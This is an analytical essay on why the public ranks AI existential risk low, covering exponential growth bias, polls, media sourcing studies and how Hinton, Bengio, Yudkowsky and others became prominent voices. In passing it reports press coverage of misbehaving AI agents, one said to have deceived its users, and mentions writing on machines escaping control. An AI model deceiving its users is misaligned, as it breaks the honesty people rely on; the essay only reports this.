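The nearest thing to a test on AI is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation on the subject. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and the people who had known least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. Nobody there seems to have been shielding themselves from the idea. But the audience wasn't representative of the public, since they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and their initial median was ten times the 5% median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

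### Doubling

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a series of rising pollution figures, and most guessed far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later work that found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it.

Suppose a measure of AI's ability starts at 1 and doubles every four months. It reaches 2 after four months, 8 after a year and 64 after two years. A person who sees the first increase and assumes the measure will keep rising by 1 every four months expects 4 after a year and 7 after two. Her forecast is half the true figure after one year and about a ninth of it after two.

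| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 64 | 7 |

The more slowly something doubles, the longer it takes people who expect straight-line growth to notice their error. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI capabilities as doubling every seven months, which multiplies them by about 3.3 in a year. A straight-line projection gives 2.7, and few people would notice the difference. After two years the figures are 10.8 and 4.4. The paper cautions that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. If it does not, people who expected less growth would have been right, even though they misjudged how doubling works.

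When pollsters ask the public when advanced AI will arrive, people often give early dates. GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, found that Americans put the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years at 54%. In 2020 the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2062. The definitions differed, but it would be hard to conclude from this comparison that the public expects advanced AI too late. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) found that the public's median forecast for artificial general intelligence was only two years away.

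The bias may matter more for what people expect after AI reaches the level of human experts. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that few Americans expect AI at that level to lead quickly to superhuman AI. Good's intelligence explosion depends on that step. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change, for reasons unrelated to misreading a curve, so doubt about the explosion isn't proof of the bias.

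Specialists make this mistake too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters underestimated how well AI would score on two difficult tests. In his follow-up contest, they guessed too low again, and AI experts guessed even lower. If the bias affects experts as much as everyone else, it can't easily explain why some experts are alarmed while the public is busy with other things.

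### Awareness rose anyway

In a footnote published in November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message of existential risk. The Existential Risk Observatory's measure of unprompted awareness of extinction risk was 24% in December 2025 and has since reached 34%.

The people counted as aware had heard that AI might end humanity and remembered it well enough to bring it up themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public pushes the idea away. Even if the website the Observatory uses to find respondents attracts unusually well-informed people, there is no obvious reason their fear of death would have weakened so quickly.

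The evidence better supports the barrier of missing reference points. The Observatory suggests that awareness may have risen because AI improved faster and because the press covered a summer of misbehaving AI agents. An agent reported to have deceived its users is much easier to picture than a machine nobody has built. If so, people began to take in the extreme risk once they could connect it to real events, which is roughly what Trippenbach and colleagues would predict.

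They could also reply that they were writing about mobilisation, which takes much more than awareness. This is fair, since AI has hardly risen among national priorities in the meantime. But their barriers aren't needed to explain a gap between worry and priority. Polls find the same gap for health care, which affects everyone directly, and people can understand a hospital bill without understanding exponential growth.

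Their treatment of nuclear war has a similar weakness. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion, and they say this was because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That explains why viewers had reference points, but not why their avoidance of death didn't keep the film from affecting them. A film about nuclear war reminds people of death at least as forcefully as an essay about superintelligence does.

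### Competition between worries

The finite pool of worry is the idea that people can only worry so much, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. The psychologist Elke Weber, among others, applied it to climate change. Some critics of extinction warnings assume something similar about attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

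*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea within AI. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In one experiment, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about catastrophe, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers repeated the measurement with more people, the rating was 0.11 points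 higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

So fear of extinction doesn't seem to reduce worry about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* endorses the result and makes the broader claim in its title. But the experiments don't show whether worry about AI competes with everyday worries like rent, and they measured reactions to only five headlines, which is much less exposure than months of news.

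AI may compete with rent for priority even if people don't have a finite pool of worry. Someone who becomes more worried about everything at once still has to rank her concerns. If a pollster asks for her two most important issues, she can add AI only by dropping another issue.

### Powerlessness and the value of one vote

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) describes a common theory of how people respond to frightening messages. According to this theory, people judge how severe the threat is, whether it could affect them, and whether they or anyone else could cope with it. If the threat and the ability to cope both seem high, they look for information and act. If the threat seems high but coping seems hopeless, they become afraid and deny or avoid the message.

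Many Americans seem close to hopeless about AI. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of adults wanted advanced AI to develop slowly under heavy regulation, yet half believed that developers would build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. In the research that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, people described technological change as something that happens to them. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the risk to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

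The theory doesn't fit perfectly. It predicts denial, but most people readily tell pollsters that they are worried, and resignation describes them better. Also, no one has shown that making people feel more capable would move AI up their list of priorities. Still, the theory helps explain why the neighbour in Ohio speaks against a data center, since his council can refuse a permit and he can attend the meeting. A person who fears that an AI company will lose control of its next model has no comparable meeting to attend.

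The economist Anthony Downs gave another explanation for political inaction in 1957, now called rational ignorance. Learning about policy takes time, and one vote almost never decides an election, so a self-interested voter has little reason to learn. Suppose a vote has one chance in ten million of being decisive, and the better AI policy is worth $100 to each American. Her expected gain from voting for it is a thousandth of a cent, too little to justify the time it takes to read a newspaper article.

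The calculation changes if she cares about other people. The same policy would be worth a total of $34 billion to 340 million Americans, and one ten-millionth of that is $3,400, enough to justify a few evenings of reading. Some people do seem to vote with others in mind. Many also have personal reasons to learn about AI, whatever their votes are worth. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their jobs or hours to it.

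A bigger problem for Downs's account is that it applies to every national issue. A single vote is no more likely to decide immigration policy than AI policy, but ten times as many Americans name immigration as the main problem. Rational ignorance may help explain why most people know little about AI policy, but it can't explain why AI ranks below other issues they have just as little reason to learn about.

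### Misjudging other people

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most of the others hold a different one. Applied to AI, the idea is that each person worries, sees nobody else voicing concern, and concludes that the worry is odd. That person then says nothing, which gives others the same impression.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises the classic evidence, which comes from studies of drinking at Princeton that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. They asked 132 students how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus, and students rated themselves as less comfortable. In a further study, 94 students gave their views on the university's ban on beer kegs, and those who believed they were out of step were less willing to act and felt more alienated. This was a correlation, so some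 students may have felt out of step because they were already alienated. Researchers have since found that people similarly underestimate how many others are concerned about climate change.

There seems to be no good test of whether people underestimate how many others worry about AI. In research on the use of AI, participants underestimated how positively other people felt about it, a mistake that would tend to make worried people overestimate how many others share their worries. People could underestimate worry at a workplace where colleagues are keen on chatbots, and overestimate it at a dinner where everyone complains about them. But the polls are now so negative, and so widely reported, that few worried Americans are likely to think they are alone.

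### Discounting the warnings for good reasons

People who give AI low priority may be weighing the warnings sensibly, although all these explanations treat low priority as a failing in the public, or at least as something to be fixed. A voter who hears Hinton and LeCun contradict each other has no easy way to tell which of them is right, and she has to pay her rent either way. Some people also have reasons to distrust the person giving the warning.

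AI researchers' own priorities give this view some support. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected their views. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% were most worried about existential risk, which did not make the top ten concerns. AI is neither distant nor mysterious to these researchers. If they seldom put extinction first, we don't need a psychological explanation for why other people worry more about the price of groceries.

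The 3% reflects a ranking, however, and is compatible with taking the risk seriously. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still be more worried about misinformation, which is already here. A 5% chance is about five times an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, and people accept seat belts, licences and speed limits to reduce that risk. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to be unsure of the number, but not to treat it as zero. To rank the risk low, a sensible person would need some further belief, such as that the danger is decades away or that no policy on offer would reduce it. Many people may well believe one of these.

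Hoes and Gilardi's findings only partly fit this. Their participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, as people who discounted the warnings would. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, and it is hard to see how anyone who had thought it through could consider human extinction about as bad as biased software. The ten-point scale may be part of the reason, since people who had already given immediate harms a high score had little room to go higher.

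In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters called extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Reasonable discounting can't explain that either, unless those voters didn't really mean what they said about extinction or believe that nothing can be done.

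## How news organisations choose whom to quote

Few voters have met an AI researcher, so most of what they hear from experts reaches them through journalists. Journalists decide how much space to give AI, which may affect how important people think it is relative to other issues. They also decide whom to quote, and so which warnings most people have a chance to hear.

### Agenda-setting

In communication research, agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. McCombs and Shaw published the classic evidence for it in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. The voters largely named the problems that their news media covered most. McCombs and Shaw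 argued that people judge an issue's importance partly from the length and position of stories about it.

A match between two lists doesn't show which caused the other. Editors may cover what their readers already care about, or a war may push an issue up both lists. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* describes a decade of follow-up work that left researchers divided over which way the influence ran, and even over whether anyone had demonstrated an effect. Experiments can settle the direction because the researchers choose who sees which news. The correlations themselves have held up well, with most later comparisons finding one of at least 0.5 between the two rankings. A study of the 1960s found a correlation of 0.78 between coverage in news magazines and answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem.

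The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives a rough test of whether more news coverage of AI leads the public to see it as a major problem. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected AI articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. They found an average of 132 a month in the six months before the launch and 842 a month in the six months after. (They call this a tenfold rise in their abstract, but these counts show a rise of about sixfold.) Yet in the spring of 2024 no more than 1% of Americans told Gallup that technology was the country's main problem.

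This is weak evidence against agenda-setting, which concerns how an issue ranks against others, because AI coverage can grow sixfold and still be a small part of the news. Even after the rise, 842 articles a month came to about one and a half per site per day, and a reader could easily go a week without opening one.

### From press release to quotation

Suppose a company announces software that finds tumours in hospital scans. Its press office emails reporters a summary, a quotation from the chief executive, and the phone number of a scientist who can talk that afternoon. One reporter, who covers technology and consumer affairs for a news website, has to file a story by four o'clock.

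*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with 17 British technology journalists. One estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did it regularly.

A reporter covering medical software may not know enough about it to judge a company's claims. J. Scott Brennen said in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* that news organisations had been cutting specialist reporting, including on science and technology. Generalists depend more on what institutions tell them. Several journalists at tabloids and online-only outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them towards topics that had drawn readers before. A story about software outperforming doctors will probably draw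 more readers than an account of how a hospital tested it.

The reporter would like to quote someone independent. She could look for a radiologist who has used similar software, but that takes time, and a stranger may not ring back or may be hard to follow. Calling the professor who gave her a good quote last month is quicker. One journalist told Brennen and colleagues that reporters who find someone with "a plausible manner" tend to "stick to them for maybe too long", especially in broadcasting.

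If a professor doesn't answer, a reporter can take a quotation from the press release or another outlet's story. A tabloid reporter who reworked material others had gathered called the practice "bridging the line with stealing". Journalists also watch other outlets to avoid missing popular stories, and they pick up the names of people to quote as well as topics.

Copying of this kind can lead to very different amounts of coverage for two equally good researchers. If the first reporter happens to phone one of them, and the next nine reporters choose whom to quote from published stories, that researcher may end the week with ten mentions and the other with none. Reporters will then already have the first researcher's number the following month.

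*The Internet and public policy* summarises an academic article based on the same interviews, which concluded that technology journalism remains "interlaced with the technology industry" in ways that may make critical reporting harder. The interviews are all British and at least seven years old, so they show how the choice of sources can narrow but can't establish how often journalists take each shortcut today. Canadian evidence is similar, however. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), based on newspapers from 2012 to 2021 and interviews with journalists, found that reporters went back to the same few AI enthusiasts, most of them computer scientists.

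The number of reporters is also small. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over 11 years, in which one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200. If a few reporters write that much of the coverage, their contacts strongly influence whom the public hears.

### Counts of sources since 2018

Several studies have counted the sources in AI coverage, using slightly different methods. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) covers 760 articles that six British outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and one in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, about twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. (The press release gives the 33% as a share of articles, but the team's later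 work describes it as a share of unique sources.)

The latest count, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), examined *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned were from civil society organisations.

| News examined | What the researchers counted | Result | Source |
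|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% from industry, about 17% from universities | Brennen and Nielsen |
| 114 British and American outlets, 1980 to September 2019 | Mentions of 299 highly cited academics | 65% went to the 16% with company jobs | Brennen and colleagues |
| *New York Times*, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% from the technology industry | Barakat |

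People from industry are the largest group in both counts, but the difference between the counts doesn't establish that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024. The counts cover different countries and kinds of outlet, and a count of unique sources gives less weight to people whom journalists quote repeatedly. Barakat also doesn't give the number of articles, so the 67% could be less precise than it looks.

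No comparable count from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. This is a serious gap because AI news has changed a great deal since early 2024. Stories about data centers, for example, give reporters reason to call residents and councillors, so industry's share of the quotations may have fallen.

### Academics with company jobs

The 2019 count is the most detailed and the easiest to misread. Brennen and colleagues started with the 150 most cited people in each country who had an academic email address and listed AI or a related specialty on Google Scholar, an index of academic work. They dropped one British researcher whose data were unreliable, then searched major news outlets for the remaining 299 names.

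Ten people received 77% of all mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. Although all the academics were leading researchers, 62% of the British ones and 56% of the American ones had no mentions.

Academic citations were a poor guide to who appeared in the news. The ten most cited academics in Britain had 27% of the citations but less than 8% of the mentions, and their American counterparts had 20% and less than 4%. In a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, citations had no significant relation to mentions. Journalists may still take academic standing into account, because everyone in this sample was near the top of the field and less prominent academics were not compared. Citation totals are also a crude measure of standing, since some physicists who use AI have very large totals because they share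 authorship with hundreds of colleagues.

A company job was a much better guide to who got mentioned. Of the 299 academics, the 49 (16%) who also had paid work at a company received 64.8% of the mentions. On average, they were each mentioned roughly nine times as often as the other 250. The ratio was 8.4 in Britain and 10.7 in the United States.

The regression gives much larger ratios, 34.6 in Britain and 20.6 in the United States. If company work were the only factor in the model, it would reproduce the simple ratios, so the difference comes from the other four factors, which are citations, length of career, sex and academic field. For example, each extra year since an American academic's first publication went with about 8% more mentions, which compounds to a factor of 2.2 over ten years. If the academics with company jobs had started ten years later than the rest, their shorter careers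 alone would predict fewer than half as many mentions. Because they would have made up that shortfall, the adjusted ratio for company work would rise from 10.7 to about 23. Brennen and colleagues don't publish the average career length of each group, so this only illustrates how an adjustment can raise the ratio.

The adjusted ratios are also very imprecise. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% range is about 11 to 108 in Britain and about 9 to 48 in the United States. The figures support only the claim "around ten times as many, and perhaps more".

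Working for a technology company plausibly leads to more news coverage, since few university press offices can match a large technology company's. But technology companies were also hiring prominent academics (one journalist complained that DeepMind had "bought up everybody"), so coverage may also lead to company jobs. The study can't separate the two effects, because it recorded each person's employer in 2019 but counted mentions as far back as 1980. If a professor became famous in 2012 and joined Google in 2018, six years of mentions from before the job would be counted as industry mentions.

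Some of the people counted as academics worked mainly for companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, qualified because he had an academic email address on Google Scholar. When ten people receive most of the mentions, two or three cases like his could account for much of the ratio.

Only 18 of the academics (6%) were women, and they received 6.7% of the mentions, so journalists mentioned women roughly in proportion to their numbers. The share was 1.4% for the ten women in Britain and 11.4% for the eight in the United States. In the American regression, being a woman was associated with about four times as many mentions, but with only eight women, one or two well-known names could produce that result. The scarcity of women near the top of the citation rankings seems to matter more than any preference among reporters, though one British outlet had begun recording the sex of its sources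 because, as one of its journalists said, "you always end up going back to certain people".

### More warnings after ChatGPT

Until recently, most studies found that AI coverage was favourable. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". He also reports that many computer scientists disagree and complain of relentlessly negative stories about killer robots. Most of the research he describes covers the years before ChatGPT, and the computer scientists' complaint has become more reasonable since then.

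Ryazanov and colleagues measured the change with software that labels the type of situation a sentence describes, which linguists call a frame, and the role each phrase plays in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for example, it would label the frame as "warning", the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. The software found 37 warnings in the six months before ChatGPT's launch and 845 in the six months after. The second period had far more text, so warnings only roughly tripled as a share of all frames.

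Labels for statements rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of the total, and labels for leadership, such as "CEO", rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Ryazanov and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT, as a commercial product, worsened the dominance of industry voices. This is a guess, because they did not record who was speaking. The count of statements includes those by ministers and critics as well as executives.

Two people then read 400 of the sentences about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, and much of the rest from references to "AI risks" that didn't explain what might go wrong. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, stayed at 1.9%. Readers therefore saw far more warnings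 in 2023, but most of the new ones were not the kind Hinton and Bengio give.

### Country and political leaning

The dangers people read about depend partly on where they live. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in 12,385 English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles, 37% of the American ones and 25% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious people appeared in 39% of the Australian articles and 31% of the American ones, the lowest share of the six countries.

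Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets in the United States by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. An article could count towards more than one kind of harm.

| Harm | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious actors | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 25% | 36% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37% | 26% |
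| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

Right-biased outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-biased outlets did, but many of their stories were about AI treating conservatives unfairly or picturing America's founders as people of colour. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Both groups of readers may tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI but mean nearly opposite things. The right-biased figures rest on only about 460 articles, but the 11-point difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

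Articles about existential risk are a small minority everywhere. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a companion study of 27 countries with overlapping data, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) found that they made up 7% of the articles that described any harm, or about 3% of all the AI articles collected. The share was 9.1% in right-biased outlets and 6.8% in left-biased ones. That gap deserves little weight because the language model sorted articles much less accurately in this study than in the six-country study, scoring 0.60 rather than 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The most striking figure, 23.1% in right-biased outlets in Oceania, probably reflects a very small sample. It and another published percentage for the same outlets exactly match what a sample of 13 articles would give if three were about existential risk.

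Stories about extinction made up only 7% of the articles on harm up to October 2024, so they could hardly have crowded out coverage of present harms by volume. However, a few prominent stories may attract more notice than hundreds of minor ones.

North American coverage of AI is gloomier than coverage elsewhere, but *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that the region's news is more negative in general, including in articles that aren't mainly about AI. Once the researchers took this into account, the region's emphasis on caution about AI shrank substantially. The gloomier AI coverage may therefore reflect the general negativity of American news, and it might help explain why Americans are so negative about AI in international polls.

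### Quoting the people who build it

A Canadian journalist defended the reliance on industry by asking Dandurand and colleagues who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". The question is fair, because companies build the most advanced systems and for many stories only they have the facts. When a company releases a model, for example, a reporter has to ask the company what it did. A high share of industry quotations may simply reflect a high share of stories about companies, and in the 2018 count most British articles on AI were about companies.

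Industry insiders give some of the most alarming warnings, so a newspaper that quoted only company staff could still print many of them. The counts of quoted sources show where people work but include little about what they said.

The case for relying on company sources is much weaker when a story is about effects. A company that makes software for detecting tumours knows how it scored in the company's tests, but may not know whether radiologists come to trust it too much or whether a hospital would have done better to hire two more radiologists. Brennen and Nielsen's study found that journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem. A good reporter covering a new drug would call the manufacturer and also a doctor with no stake in its sales, and there is no obvious reason to hold AI companies to a lower standard.

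Quoting a professor doesn't guarantee independence either, as the 49 academics with company jobs show. Readers could take this into account if articles mentioned the jobs, but the 2019 study didn't check whether they did. Barakat noticed that the *New York Times* introduced company staff as "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The paper also tended to present people from universities and campaign groups as sceptics, whatever they had said.

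To find out whether journalists rely too much on companies, researchers would have to count sources separately in stories about what a company has built and stories about what AI does to people. None of the published counts does this. It would not be surprising if industry supplied two-thirds of the quotations in the first group, but the same share would be hard to defend in stories about unemployment or welfare fraud, where economists and claimants know things that AI companies don't.

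## How a few people became the public voices of AI risk

A handful of leading AI academics get most of the news mentions, and citation counts hardly predict which ones. Decades-old sociological research on how scientists become famous explains fairly well why the public hears about AI risk from Geoffrey Hinton rather than from the many others who could make his argument. It explains less well why the public heard from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was almost unknown until he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

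### What makes a scientist visible

In *The Visible Scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell studied a few American scientists whom reporters called constantly, including the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and Linus Pauling, the chemist who had signed *The Triple Revolution*. She found that they tended to work on a topic already in the news, hold controversial opinions, speak well, and have a colourful image and a sound scientific reputation. The reputation had to be good enough for reporters to take them seriously, but not the best in the field. Most scientists who wanted to influence policy sat on advisory committees, but these scientists went straight to the public, and some of their colleagues resented them for it.

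Recognition also builds on itself. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who already have receive more. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), he argued that when two scientists make the same discovery, or write a paper together, the better-known one gets most of the credit. His evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later wrote that she should have been his co-author.

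Famous scientists may get more credit because they are better. To separate the effect of quality from that of earlier success, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above and just below the cut-off. The two groups were almost equally good, but the winners received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years, partly because the losers applied less often. Reporters are less able than grant committees to judge a researcher's work, so the effect on press attention could easily be as strong, though this is a guess.

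Goodell and Merton both start from the person. Gil Eyal and Larissa Buchholz (2010) proposed starting from the intervention, the act by which somebody brings specialised knowledge into a public argument. An article or a resignation can be an intervention, and the person who makes it need not be a professor or a celebrity. Patrick Baert's positioning theory (2012) adds that every intervention places the speaker in relation to other people, for example as their critic or ally. The speaker doesn't control whether this works, because it depends on what is going on at the time and on whether other people confirm the position. Baert later traced Jean-Paul Sartre's sudden fame in 1945 partly to his writing about responsibility while France was putting its wartime collaborators on trial.

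### Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom

Hawking was a cosmologist who had never worked on AI. On 1 May 2014 the *Independent* printed an article he wrote with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. It was timed to a Johnny Depp film about a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Russell was the only AI specialist among them, and Wilczek had a Nobel Prize, but the headline named only Hawking. That December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and newspapers around the world repeated it.

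Hawking had all of Goodell's traits except a topic already in the news, which the film supplied. His influence is harder to assess. He helped to open a research centre on AI at Cambridge in 2016 and made it easier for other scientists to raise the subject without sounding odd, but no law or policy seems to have resulted from his warnings. His fame was also a weakness, because anyone who disliked his message could correctly reply that AI was not his field.

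Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, needed a more famous person's endorsement to reach the public. In 2003 he had published a short paper containing his best-known example, a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because that is its goal, but few people outside a small circle noticed. In July 2014 a university press published his book *Superintelligence*, a dense and mostly humourless account of how a machine might escape control. In August Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that it was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book became a bestseller, Bill Gates recommended it, and Sam Altman, then head of a start-up investment firm, called it the best thing he had seen on the topic.

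These readers had a lot of money. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded, for research on making AI safe. That December Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI. Bostrom can therefore take some credit for the first large grants in AI safety, and he bears some responsibility for OpenAI, one of the companies that later worried him. It is hard to know how much Musk's endorsement added, because Hawking had put the subject in the newspapers a few months earlier. Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in April 2024.

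### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian profiled Bostrom for the *New Yorker* and also spoke to Hinton, who told him that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. The remark was an aside deep in a long article, but it is still one of Hinton's main arguments.

Hinton made news around the world in May 2023 when he left Google and told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he was worried about AI. ChatGPT had been out for five months, so readers had seen for themselves what the technology could do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had also changed his mind about timing, having previously believed that general AI was decades away. He had given up a job, which made the story about his conscience as well, and reporters liked the nickname "godfather of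 AI". Some of them cast him as a whistleblower against Google. He corrected them the same day, saying that he had left so he could speak without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had acted responsibly.

In October 2024 Geoffrey Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for their early work on neural networks. He used the prize to repeat his warning about AI, including in his banquet speech in Stockholm, though it has no bearing on whether his forecasts are right. Hinton had earlier shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and with Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is nonsense. Newspapers could now call Hinton a Nobel laureate, a title neither of the other two had.

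On 13 November 2026 Hinton spoke with the leaders of the 27 European Union countries in Dublin, at their first summit devoted to AI. The other outside guest was Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, called Hinton "the field's most prominent worrier" and described an agenda that put competitiveness first. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) describes a discussion of how Europe could build up its AI industry while developing the technology responsibly. Hinton was invited because of his reputation, but the leaders had called the meeting mainly to discuss catching up with the United States and China.

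Bengio, the most cited living computer scientist, has used a similar reputation differently, spending much of his time on the sort of work that Goodell's visible scientists avoided. He testified to the US Senate in 2023 and chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts summarise the evidence on AI risks for some thirty governments. He has also signed nearly every major open letter on the subject. He is probably less famous than Hinton but may well have had more influence on what officials read.

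### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky never went to high school or university. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He found his readers online, through hundreds of essays on how to reason and a very long Harry Potter fan fiction. He lacked a conventional scientific reputation but strongly displayed Goodell's other four traits.

For twenty years, Yudkowsky's most important readers were people who went on to build AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in general AI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing, but if even half of this is true, Yudkowsky achieved nearly the opposite of what he wanted.

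Eliezer Yudkowsky became known to the wider public in March 2023, when *Time* published his argument that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban. A reporter asked about it at the White House the next day. In September 2025, he and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Trippenbach and colleagues expected most people to dismiss such a stark message. The book's success is only weak evidence against them, because a book can make the list by selling thousands of copies in a week, and most buyers may have already agreed with its title.

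### Jacob Coxon

Coxon was 27 and had trained language models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he announced his resignation on X in seven posts, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Scoop* the next day. He had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares there vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared what the race would lead to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

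Other insiders had already resigned with the same message and better credentials. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI when he left in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg reports that Leike's post got 6.1 million views. A post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 1 million. Coxon's first post had more than 115 million views by the evening after he wrote it. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), put the count at 169 million on 13 September, about 28 times Leike's figure.

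X counts a view each time it shows somebody a post, so one person can account for several views. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, treated the count as more than 100 million people reached overnight, but the true number must be lower. Most people who saw the first post probably didn't go on to read the others. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post about AI killing us all with a count of 24.1 million, about a fifth of what the first post already had. Even so, the gap between Coxon and Leike is far too large for this to explain, since X counts views the same way for both.

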